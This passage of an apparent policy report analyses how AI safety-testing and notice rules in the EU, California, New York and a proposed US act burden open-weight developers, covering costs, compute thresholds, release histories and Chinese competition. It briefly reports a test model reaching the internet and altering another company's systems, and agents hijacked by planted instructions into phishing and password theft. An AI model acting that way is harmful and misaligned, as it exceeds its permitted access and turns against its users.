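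The estimate also leaves out computing costs. OpenAI's automated search for attacks on GPT-5.6 used the equivalent of 700,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $1 million at an assumed $1.50 an hour. Four private firms also attacked the same models' safeguards. If each assigned three people for 25 working days, their work would have cost $900,000 in total at The Future Society's daily rate. Adding both sums to the table's staff and document costs gives roughly $3 million for a frontier model, excluding secure facilities, outside lawyers and delay.

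Rinehart (2025), an opponent of regulation, asked several AI models how many hours a company would need to comply with an early version of the RAISE Act. Their estimates, reported in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. The Future Society's lowest figure for internal evaluations, five people working for three months, is similar at about 2,500 hours. Asking language models is a weak way to estimate compliance time, and the two figures cover different tasks, but neither estimate suggests that staff time alone would trouble a company that can afford to train a frontier model.

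Official estimates say little about developers' costs. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) estimated the state Justice Department's costs at $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year afterward, but gave no figure for companies. The Commerce Department's estimate of 5,000 hours a year for its 2024 proposal covered reporting but not testing. In Europe, the Code of Practice says only that managing systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources", according to *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*. That article also cites a German government estimate of about $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year afterward, but the estimate is for a high-risk AI system, which is subject to different requirements from a general-purpose model.

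Some newer rules add costs that these estimates leave out. New York will charge large developers part of the cost of running its oversight office, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). If the office cost $2 million a year and five companies split that equally, each would pay $400,000. Of the three state laws, only Illinois's requires outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

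Secure facilities are the hardest cost to estimate. Closed developers already have commercial reasons to protect their weights from theft, so a security rule may add little to their costs. A developer that plans to publish its weights needs that protection only until release.

### Why a fixed cost weighs more on a small developer

Suppose three companies each spend $3 million a year to test and document one model. The first has an annual AI budget of $5 billion, the second $500 million and the third $50 million. The expense is 0.06 percent of the first budget, 0.6 percent of the second and 6 percent of the third. The smallest company could instead employ eight or nine technical staff with that money, based on the $350,000 per employee that the Institute for Progress uses for CAISI.

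Compliance costs don't fall much for smaller models, and documentation costs the same for every model. In The Future Society's table, investment rises 33-fold from the smallest model to the largest, while compliance costs rise by only about 70 percent.

By contrast, if a 10-day wait means 10 days of lost sales, it costs a company of any size about 2.7 percent of a year's revenue from the model. A young company may still find the wait harder because it has little else to sell to cover its bills. Reflection AI, an American start-up that publishes its models' weights, agreed to pay $150 million a month for computing from July 2026, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). That is about $5 million a day, more than the $3 million total for testing and documents. Reflection could use the computers to train its next model during the wait, but it would have to keep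 paying for them without income from the delayed one.

### Which open-weight developers the thresholds cover

Most rules spare small developers by using the amount of computing in training as the first test of whether the rules apply. Analysts often estimate the number of training operations as six times the number of active parameters (those the model uses to process one token) times the number of tokens in the training text.

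Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, nearly four times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, from the same year, has 340 billion parameters and was trained on 9 trillion tokens, which took about 1.8 × 10^25 operations. Both models were on the market before August 2025, so the companies have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance. Mistral Large 2 has 123 billion parameters and would have crossed the threshold after about 14 trillion tokens of training. Meta trained Llama on more tokens than that, so Mistral's model probably crossed the threshold too. Mistral signed the Code of Practice, but companies without systemic-risk models can also sign, so its signature doesn't show whether the model did.

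OpenAI is clearly covered because of its closed models. The *SB 53 FAQs*, written in 2025 about an earlier draft of California's law, named OpenAI and xAI as the only companies publicly known to have passed 10^26 operations. Training OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b took about 3 × 10^24 operations, which is below every threshold. An early version of New York's bill could have covered small models like this one if their developers had trained them on a larger model's outputs (distillation), according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). The final law relies on the computing threshold instead.

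The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, publishes its training data and code as well as its weights. The largest version of its Olmo 3, released in November 2025, has 32 billion parameters and was trained on about 6 trillion tokens. Training took roughly 1.2 × 10^24 operations, about a ninth of the EU's threshold and 1 percent of the American one. New York exempts universities, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes, but Ai2 isn't one, so that exemption wouldn't cover it if it trained a model above the threshold.

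| Developer | EU duties for systemic risk | California and New York | FRONTIER Act, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Yes | Large, once it starts a model above 10^26 | Very large, on the same condition |
| Nvidia | Yes | Large, on the same condition | Very large, on the same condition |
| OpenAI | Yes, but not for gpt-oss | Large, but gpt-oss is not a frontier model | Very large, but gpt-oss is not a frontier model |
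| Mistral | Probably | No public sign that it has passed 10^26 | No public sign that it has passed 10^26 |
| Reflection AI | Probably not yet | Probably not yet | Probably not yet, but could soon be large |
| Ai2 | No | No | No |

#### Reflection AI and the middle of the range

Reflection shows how quickly a new company can come within reach of the rules. Its first open-weight model, Beam, has 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active, according to Turing Post. Beam would have needed about 71 trillion training tokens to cross the EU's threshold and ten times as many to cross the American one, so it is probably below both unless Reflection also used a lot of reinforcement learning.

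Reflection's next model could be different, because one month of the company's payments would cover a training run of 10^26 operations at the rental price used above. Seven payments would also take the company past $1 billion, the FRONTIER Act's spending test for a large developer, by January 2027. Reflection would still have to earn more than $50 million over 36 months to count as large. Under the U.S. House text, if it met all three tests after the act's first year, it would have 90 days to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor. The auditor would need experience with specialists in frontier safety and no financial ties to the company, which could leave few firms to choose from.

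The usual definition of a small business fits AI start-ups badly. When the Commerce Department certified in 2024 that its reporting rule would spare small businesses, it used a limit of $47 million in annual revenue, according to the Federal Register. An AI start-up could stay under that limit while spending more than $1 billion a year on computing.

A change of ownership can also change whether a developer meets the revenue thresholds. California counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, according to McGuireWoods' *California's First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). Turing Post mentions reports in October that Nvidia was in talks to invest more in Reflection or buy it, but no deal had been completed. If Nvidia bought Reflection, the company would immediately meet every revenue threshold, though it would still need to train a large enough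 model to be covered.

Cheaper computing will gradually bring smaller companies under the rules. If prices fell by 30 percent a year, a training run that costs $140 million today would cost about $48 million in three years. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the thresholds but not lower them, and would require a review at least every two years. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also recommends replacing the measure itself when it no longer identifies the right companies.

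Europe instead makes some duties lighter for companies with fewer than 750 employees and no more than €150 million in turnover. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the measures include simpler document templates and lower caps on penalties. None of the listed measures would excuse these companies from evaluating a model with systemic risk.

### Paying for compliance with a free model

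A closed developer can recover its compliance costs from its customers. An open-weight developer collects nothing when someone runs a downloaded copy, and other companies can sell access to the same model.

Suppose a closed developer and an open-weight developer each spend $3 million on compliance and make a profit of 10 cents for every million tokens their own servers process. The closed developer recovers the $3 million after 30 trillion tokens. If other companies handle three-quarters of the open model's use, its developer recovers the $3 million only after people run 120 trillion tokens through the model. The gap would exist even if the two developers were the same size.

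Some open-weight developers earn money in ways other than charging for those models. Nvidia sells the chips that run models, so a popular free model can increase chip sales no matter who hosts it. Meta makes most of its money from advertising, and OpenAI can pay for gpt-oss with income from its closed models. Reflection plans to keep its datasets and training methods private and sell AI services to businesses and governments, according to Particle News' *Nvidia Leads $2 Billion Round for Reflection AI*. Ai2 has no comparable business and would have to pay for compliance from its research budget.

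A developer that releases its models for free may earn too little to reach California's $500 million revenue threshold, but the EU's systemic-risk duties apply regardless of revenue.

### When a modifier takes on the duties

Most companies that use open-weight models never train one from scratch. New York's law does not cover companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. It is harder to determine whether the law covers a company that trains one of those models further.

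Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of a new model only if the changes significantly alter the model's abilities, generality or systemic risk. The rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original, which for Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing the original took, the threshold is 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models.

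Above the threshold, the modifier of an ordinary general-purpose model mainly has to document its own changes and the data it added, while the modifier of a systemic-risk model has to notify the Commission and take on the full duties to assess and reduce risk. The Commission reasons that the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen the effects of such a large change.

The Commission expected few modifications to cross the line when it issued the guidelines, but at least one well-known product appears to have done so since. The coding-tool company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. A Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor therefore used about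 three times as much computing as went into the base model, or nine times the Commission's line of one-third. If the base took 5 × 10^24 operations, Cursor's own training took about 1.5 × 10^25, enough by itself to exceed the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

A downstream company can also become responsible for a model without training anything. If a developer first releases a model outside the EU and clearly excludes the EU market, the Commission treats a company that builds it into a product for Europe as the model's provider. A large developer could therefore use a line in its license to avoid the EU's duties and leave them to a much smaller business, which may know little about how the model was trained. The guidelines are not binding, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and the EU's Court of Justice would make the final ruling.

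It is unclear whether California's law and the FRONTIER Act cover companies that only lightly fine-tune a model. A small company covered by either would mainly have to publish a short report and disclose serious incidents, but it could still be expensive if the company had to pay lawyers to determine whether it was covered.

### Whether closed developers want rules that burden rivals

On June 2, 2026, the day President Trump signed the voluntary order, OpenAI called for a mandatory system. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed requiring a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release, once the agency had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a launch, and a developer could release its model without penalty if the agency missed a legal deadline. Large developers would also need annual audits. OpenAI said the framework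 should reduce risk "without locking today's industry structure into law".

The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* judged that OpenAI's position probably reflected both real safety concerns and business interests, because mandatory reviews would favor large, well-funded companies. Before OpenAI made its proposal, Omaar (2024) had warned in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* that even reporting rules based on computing thresholds could burden open-source projects.

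The thresholds weaken the simplest version of this argument. The *SB 53 FAQs* put the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations in the high tens of millions of dollars, more than early-stage start-ups can afford. OpenAI wanted its own proposal to apply only to the most capable models. In September, OpenAI's *AI policy window* added that the rules should cover a handful of well-resourced laboratories and should not become "open-weights policy by another name". A rule with these limits would not apply to Ai2 or a company fine-tuning a small model.

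It would also barely affect OpenAI's closest competitors, Anthropic and Google, which already test their models with government agencies and can afford the same staff and auditors. OpenAI's record is also complicated, since it opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 and now wants a federal law to override state rules on frontier safety. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Zvi welcomed OpenAI's plan to concentrate responsibility in CAISI, though he thought some of its priorities conflicted.

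The critics' case is stronger for newer companies that are rich enough to reach the frontier. OpenAI has already paid to build testing teams and relationships with officials, so a mandate would cost it little extra. A company such as Reflection would have to build both while trying to catch up. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage considered the European draft's most demanding requirements mostly feasible for big companies, but that doesn't show that a new company could meet them.

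One part of OpenAI's plan could also favor closed models directly. It would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognized safety evaluation, and evaluators would test each system as deployed, with its safeguards. A closed service might need only one evaluation, while an open-weight model hosted by ten contractors with different filters might need ten. OpenAI could fix this by letting one evaluation of the underlying weights count toward all ten, but its plan calls for testing the whole system "rather than the underlying model in isolation".

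How much any of this helped OpenAI would depend on how quickly CAISI could test models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that the testing requirement would have force only if the agency could keep up with releases, because developers could launch once the deadline passed. The deadline protects small rivals from a long wait but weakens the safety case for the rule. OpenAI's motives are hard to establish from outside, but lawmakers don't need to know them to correct terms that favor one kind of developer.

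### Size and openness compared

The earlier figures can be used to separate the effect of a developer's size from the effect of openness. Suppose every developer pays $3 million for ordinary compliance, and those that publish weights pay another $1 million to test maliciously modified versions of their models.

| Annual AI budget | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 0.06% of budget | 0.08% |
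| $50 million | 6% | 8% |

A small developer's compliance burden is 100 times a large developer's, while publishing weights increases the burden by a third. Most of the routine disadvantage that people attribute to openness therefore comes from being small. Existing thresholds exempt developers with small training runs, which removes much of that disadvantage. Ai2 avoids most of these costs, and Meta and Nvidia can easily pay them.

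Openness matters more when a test finds a problem that a filter can't fix once the weights are public, because the developer might then have to repeat a $140 million training run. Nvidia could absorb that loss. Reflection would lose about a month of its computing budget, and a company with $200 million in total funding might not survive. The most exposed developers are therefore those that have enough money to cross the thresholds but can't afford to train a frontier model twice.

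## What open-weight developers released as the rules arrived

If notice and testing rules push developers away from open weights, their releases should change. A company might offer a model only through an API, publish the weights of a weaker model, or exclude some countries from a release. Meta has done all three since 2024. Other developers have kept publishing weights over the same period, though mostly for models too small to fall under the strictest duties.

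### Releases beside the rules

The table lists major releases beside the rules that took effect or changed at about the same time. Many of the release dates come from Epoch AI. "Multimodal" models handle images or other media as well as text.

| Date | Rules | Weights published | Restricted or kept closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | EU AI Act enters into force, with no duties yet for general-purpose models | Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.2's multimodal models, for EU companies |
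| December 2024 to January 2025 | President Trump revokes Biden's order | DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | |
| April 2025 | | Llama 4 | Llama 4, for EU companies |
| July 2025 | Commission publishes the Code of Practice | Kimi K2, Qwen3-235B update | |
| August 2025 | EU duties apply from August 2 | gpt-oss (August 5) | |
| November to December 2025 | | Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek-V3.2, Mistral Large 3, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano | |
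| January to February 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect on January 1 | Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 | |
| April 2026 | | Google's Gemma 4, Kimi K2.6 | Meta's Muse Spark (April 8) |
| June to July 2026 | Order 14409 signed on June 2 | GLM-5.2 | Muse Spark 1.1 |
| August 2026 | Commission can enforce the EU duties; White House finishes its framework | Meta's Muse Glimmer | |
| September to October 2026 | | Muse Spark Open (October 15) | Muse Spark 1.3, Muse Wonder |

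Developers kept releasing open-weight models after each of these dates. OpenAI published gpt-oss three days after the EU duties began, and new open-weight models came out within weeks of California's law taking effect. Only Meta clearly changed course, when it decided to keep Muse Spark closed eight months after the EU duties began and 14 weeks after California's did.

The steady flow of releases is limited evidence of the rules' effect, because the strictest duties probably didn't apply to most of these models. Epoch AI estimates that gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 each took between 4.2 × 10^24 and 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, which is roughly half the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a twentieth of California's.

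These four models are well short of the threshold. If developers had kept their models small to avoid the rules, as Narayanan and colleagues feared in 2023, one would expect the models to cluster just below it. DeepSeek-V3 had already taken 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train in 2024, before any EU duty applied. Many developers have also adopted designs that use only a small part of the model for each token, which reduces the computing needed for training.

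### Licenses that left out European companies

In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would keep its upcoming multimodal Llama models out of the EU because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". The exclusion took effect with Llama 3.2 that September. The *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) grants worldwide rights but requires users to follow a separate use policy, which contains the exclusion. Llama 4's use policy also denies rights in multimodal models to individuals living in the EU and companies based there. All of Meta's published Llama 4 models were multimodal, so EU companies could not build on any of them.

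According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the exclusion still let a company based outside the EU sell Europeans a product built on these models and have its staff in Europe work on it. The restriction therefore hurt European developers most, because they could not build on the models, while foreign rivals could sell products built on them to the same customers.

Meta blamed regulation, and Axios reported that the company's dispute was over the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, not the AI Act. Meta wanted to train models on public Facebook and Instagram posts. In June 2024 it received an order to pause training on Europeans' data, and privacy regulators then sent it dozens of questions.

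Meta's European releases support this account. Meta offered Llama 3.1 405B, a text-only model, in the EU even though it was far above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The largest Llama 3.2 model it withheld there had 90 billion parameters. A company trying to avoid the AI Act would have had more reason to withhold the 405B model.

The United Kingdom has a nearly identical privacy law, but Meta still planned to release the multimodal models there. A Meta representative complained that European regulators took much longer than others to interpret existing law. If so, uncertainty about a rule restricted an open-weight release, although the rule did not concern safety testing. Meta may also have been bargaining. Withholding a popular free model put pressure on regulators to let it train on European data, which it pointed out Google and OpenAI were already doing.

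### Meta, Mistral and the Code of Practice

Meta announced on July 18, 2025 that it would not sign the EU's Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the code created legal uncertainties for model developers and went far beyond the AI Act (Kroet, 2025). He also warned that it could slow AI progress in Europe (The Decoder, *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*). These objections apply to closed models as much as to open ones.

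The Act still applied to Meta after it refused to sign the code. EU officials said companies that didn't sign might face greater scrutiny, according to BABL AI's *Meta Refuses to Sign EU’s AI Code, Citing Legal Overreach* (2025). Meta still brought its next major model, Muse Spark, to the EU market. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) gives the EU release date as April 8, 2026, the day Meta announced the model. The Act requires such a summary for both open and closed models.

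Mistral also disliked the timetable and was among the European companies that asked the EU to delay the Act for two years. The Commission declined, but Mistral signed the code anyway. According to Özcan and colleagues, Mistral's published safety framework at the time covered only the filtering of users' inputs, while Meta already had a broader one, so Mistral may have had more work to do. The work of writing a framework therefore probably doesn't explain Meta's refusal. Disclosure may have mattered more, since Meta had released Llama 4 without publishing an assessment against its own framework, and the code would have required a report to the AI Office for any model with systemic risk.

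Mistral continued to publish weights after signing. In December 2025, four months after the duties began to apply, it released Mistral Large 3, a 675-billion-parameter model, under the permissive Apache 2.0 license. Mistral also has its own reasons to release open weights, which Özcan and colleagues describe as part of its pitch to help France gain sovereignty in AI. It has also sold closed models since early 2024, so its mix of open and closed releases predates the duties.

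### From Llama to Muse Spark and back

Muse Spark was the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark*. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that, unlike Meta's earlier models, it launched without open weights (*Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*).

Six months later, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave the clearest explanation of the company's policy. He said Meta would "generally not open-source our most powerful models", citing "both safety and capabilities" (Constantin, 2026, *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*). He didn't mention regulation. Meta had been quick to blame European rules in 2024 and 2025, so the omission is some evidence that those rules were not the main reason this time.

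Commercial strategy explains Meta's move to closed models and its return to open weights better than regulation does. Llama 4 had fallen short of expectations, and *Life After Llama* notes that Muse Spark led in some health and multimodal tests but lagged in coding and in tasks for AI agents. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* suggests that Meta closed its models to chase Anthropic and OpenAI, then returned to open weights as the cost of running AI rose and businesses wanted more control over their models. Regulation alone does not easily explain the return, because Meta resumed publishing weights just as the Commission gained its enforcement powers.

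Fear of copying could also have played a part in Meta's decision to close Muse Spark. Closed weights stop rivals from building directly on a model, although rivals can still train their own models on its answers. Meta had long tried to limit what its largest competitors could do, and the Llama 3.2 license required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. But Meta had also relaxed a protection against copying. The Llama 2 and Llama 3 licenses barred developers from training other models on their answers, while licenses from Llama 3.1 onward allow it with attribution. The licenses therefore don't show that Meta was becoming more worried about copying before it closed Muse Spark.

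The evidence for a specific safety finding is weaker. During a cybersecurity test, Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because an outside testing company had misconfigured the system, and it altered another company's internal systems. *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that Meta disclosed this on August 5. Muse Spark had been closed since April, and Meta still planned to publish a newer version, Muse Spark 1.2, after the disclosure.

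#### Publishing the second-best model

Meta returned to open weights in August with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse Spark. When Meta launched the stronger Muse Spark 1.3 on September 2, it still planned to publish the weights of version 1.2 but had not decided about 1.3, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). On October 12 it launched its new frontier model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. Three days later it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as version 1.2.

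Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model received extra safety training and met the company's own thresholds for release. The thresholds matter more than the training, which users can cheaply undo. The license has what Meta calls limited commercial terms. Chen's *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (2026) treats the release as a change of direction, but Meta still keeps the weights of its best model private.

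Constantin points out that this split suits the EU AI Act, which excuses open-source models from some documentation unless they pose systemic risk. The exemption could encourage a company to publish a weaker model, but it gives no reason to close one with systemic risk, because the company has the same duties either way. The exemption also requires a free and open license. Muse Glimmer's Apache 2.0 license meets that requirement, but the commercial limits on Muse Spark Open may disqualify it.

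It is also unclear whether Muse Spark Open is large enough to face the heavier duties. It uses 42 billion parameters for each token, so it would cross the EU's threshold after about 40 trillion tokens of training. That is around two and a half times as many tokens as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, which is plausible for a newer model. If Muse Spark Open crossed the threshold, Meta published it despite the duties; otherwise, the release is consistent with rules that steer companies towards publishing smaller models.

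Companies that signed the code follow much the same pattern. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b two days before it launched GPT-5 as a closed model. On Epoch AI's index, gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8 and GPT-5 scored 150, a gap of about eight months at the recent pace of progress. Google released Gemma 4 but kept its leading Gemini models closed. Selling the best model and giving away a weaker one would make commercial sense even without the code.

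Nvidia's record is weaker evidence of the rules' effects. The company kept releasing open-weight models after the EU duties began, including Nemotron 3 Nano in December 2025, but that model has about 30 billion parameters and falls far below the threshold. Nvidia might also keep releasing open models even if compliance became expensive, because they help it sell chips.

### How far open models trail closed ones

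A rule that held back open-weight models more than closed ones should widen the gap between them. In its latest estimate across many kinds of benchmark, from May 2026, Epoch AI put the best open-weight models an average of four months behind the best closed ones. The gap in scores was 8 points, with a 90 percent range of 7 to 11.

To measure the lag, Epoch AI found the highest-scoring open-weight model available on each day from January 1 to May 28. It then looked for the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that model. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. An open model counted as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5 percent of these recalculations.

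That is a generous standard. If the open model's main score had to be higher than the older leader's, the average lag would be six months. The score gap also suggests a longer lag, since 8 points is nearly seven months' progress at the recent pace. Epoch AI also warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests and that closed developers don't always release their best models, both of which would make the true gap larger.

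The estimated lag has grown by only one month from Epoch AI's earlier average of three months and 7 points, which covered January 2023 to October 2025. That increase is smaller than the two-month difference that comes from the choice of standard. The two periods also differ greatly in length, so the earlier average could hide swings as large as the later change. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 Epoch AI report that put the lag at 5 to 22 months depending on the task, but its method was too different for a comparison to show a trend.

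Other measures give somewhat longer lags:

- *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones.
- CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In hacking it matched a model from February.
- UK AISI put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind in hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months for the open models it had tested earlier.
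- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate that GLM-5.3 trailed by six to seven months in hacking.

UK AISI's results suggest that the hacking gap was narrowing in the year California's law took effect. Epoch AI later estimated a longer gap, but it used different tests, so its estimate doesn't show that the trend reversed.

One company's choice can also substantially change the gap between closed and open-weight models. In May, Muse Spark scored 155.1 on the index, while the best closed model, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 159.4 and Kimi K2.6, a leading open-weight model, scored 151.6. (Epoch AI has since revised some of its scores.) If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights, the gap that spring would have been about 4 points instead of 8. That difference is far larger than the small change in Epoch AI's average, and there is little evidence that regulation motivated Meta's decision.

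### What a before-and-after comparison can establish

The record shows that open-weight releases did not collapse generally after the EU and California rules took effect, but it could miss smaller losses, such as a few models that developers kept closed or published a month late. Companies can also react before a rule applies, so a comparison that starts on the effective date may miss part of the effect.

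Suppose developers publish an average of one major open-weight model a month, at random times. If a rule cut that rate in half, researchers would need about two years of data on each side of the change to see it clearly. For a 10 percent cut, they would need more than 60 years on each side. No statistical method can detect a modest effect in a record this short, especially when most of the models fall below the thresholds.

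A better comparison would follow models just above and just below a threshold, before and after the rule, but there are too few such models yet. The clearest cases above the EU's threshold, Llama 3.1 405B and Nemotron-4 340B, both came out in 2024, before the duties applied.

Information about releases that never happened would help more. In 2025 Meta was training Llama 4 Behemoth, a model probably well above the EU's threshold, but it never published the weights. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that Meta was postponing the model because its engineers were struggling to improve it enough. EU duties began that August, so the dates alone might suggest that they were the reason. OpenAI's delay of gpt-oss also has a public reason.

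To separate such cases, researchers would need to know when a developer first planned to publish a model's weights, its intended release date, and each later change to the plan, with the reason recorded at the time. They would also need the test results the company had when it decided. Explanations given afterward are less reliable because a company may prefer to blame a regulator for a weak model or describe a commercial decision as a safety measure.

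Regulators could collect some of this information through a notice rule, just as the EPA's rule left a record of the chemicals that companies withdrew. The EU's notice is often due well before release. If developers also had to state in it whether they intended to publish the weights, the Commission could count how many of those plans changed and ask why.

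## Models released from other countries

A government can delay a model's release only if it has leverage over the developer. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 when American officials asked it to. But a Chinese company can post its model's weights online, and Americans can download them the same day, even if no one has notified the U.S. government. A national testing rule therefore mainly affects domestic developers, even if its text doesn't distinguish between them and foreign ones.

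Some laws, such as the EU's AI Act, cover foreign developers, but the European Commission would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no European office. The US framework relies on developers' goodwill. Joseph Hoefer of the public affairs firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for leading Chinese models.

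### The substitution argument

Opponents of domestic testing rules argue that users won't wait for a delayed American model when they can download a Chinese one. The argument has four steps, and each needs something different to be true:

1. The rule delays a domestic open-weight model or leads its developer to keep it closed. The review has to outlast the developer's own launch work, and foreign rivals must not be waiting too.
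2. Users adopt a foreign model. One of similar quality and price has to exist, and users must be unwilling to wait or to pay for a closed domestic model.
3. The safety gain shrinks. The foreign model has to be about as useful to attackers as the delayed one, or less safe for ordinary users.
4. Domestic influence shrinks. Users have to stay with the foreign model once the domestic one arrives, and their staying has to benefit the foreign developer or its government.

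A delay erases a domestic model's lead over foreign models only if the delay is longer than the lead. In mid-2026, American open-weight models had no lead. CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. A month later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat it on hacking tests. No testing rule is known to have delayed an American rival to either model.

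Foreign developers sometimes delay releasing weights too. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at exploiting software flaws. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying weights. If an American rule had delayed a rival model by the same two weeks, neither developer would have gained on the other.

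### How widely people use Chinese models

Chinese open-weight models have many American users. Fortune (2026) reported that in one week of June 2026, the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models, came from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi. The government's restrictions on Claude Fable 5 came late that week, so they can explain little of the ranking. OpenRouter attracts customers who compare prices, and its ranking doesn't count companies' direct purchases from OpenAI or Anthropic, or models that people run on their own machines.

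Download figures are more mixed. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose nearly 1,000 percent between January and September 2025. But CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November, had only a tenth as many first-month downloads from the hosting site Hugging Face as DeepSeek R1, and less than a twentieth as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss. Those ratios imply that gpt-oss had about twice R1's first-month downloads or more. OpenAI had postponed gpt-oss by about three weeks for safety tests, so a delay of that length did not stop an American model from gaining users.

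Alibaba's Qwen models may matter more than either. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes them as widely used by developers worldwide. Nobody has a reliable count of users for any of these models, because a single download can serve one hobbyist or a company with millions of customers.

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint investigation of American companies' use of Chinese models. The committees had requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. They found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the economy, but that much of this use was hard to track because a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product. Companies chose these models for their cost, their near-frontier performance and the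 freedom to customize them. The committees also concluded that the United States had no open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers wanted.

That finding weakens the substitution argument against testing rules. Companies moved to Chinese models before any American rule required an open-weight developer to wait, so such rules can't have caused the move. A new rule could still speed it up, especially if it made an American developer stop releasing open-weight models.

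### What happens to the safety gain

By the logic of marginal risk, holding back a domestic model protects people only until an equally dangerous foreign one appears:

> days of protection = the shorter of (days the model is held back, days until an equally dangerous foreign model is available)

Suppose testers find a dangerous ability in an American model, and its developer needs 34 extra days to retrain it. If a Chinese developer publishes an equally dangerous model 20 days into the delay, the delay provides only 20 days of protection. If such a model is already available, the delay provides none. If the American model is well ahead of every other open-weight model, the delay provides the full 34 days, which defenders can use to repair software. The substitution argument is therefore weakest for the most advanced models, which are the ones that worry officials most.

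Ordinary users face a different risk, agent hijacking, in which someone plants instructions in a web page or email that lead an AI agent to work against its user. In CAISI's 2025 tests, agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

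With a ratio that high, a little switching can cancel the benefit of testing. Suppose a rule leads 10 percent of users to move from an American model to one that is 12 times as easy to hijack. Even if testing eliminated hijacking for the other 90 percent, the average risk would be 1.2 times what it was before. This example probably exaggerates the present danger, because the American models in CAISI's comparison were mostly closed, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was potentially harder to hijack than the earlier Chinese models it had tested.

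### What happens to influence

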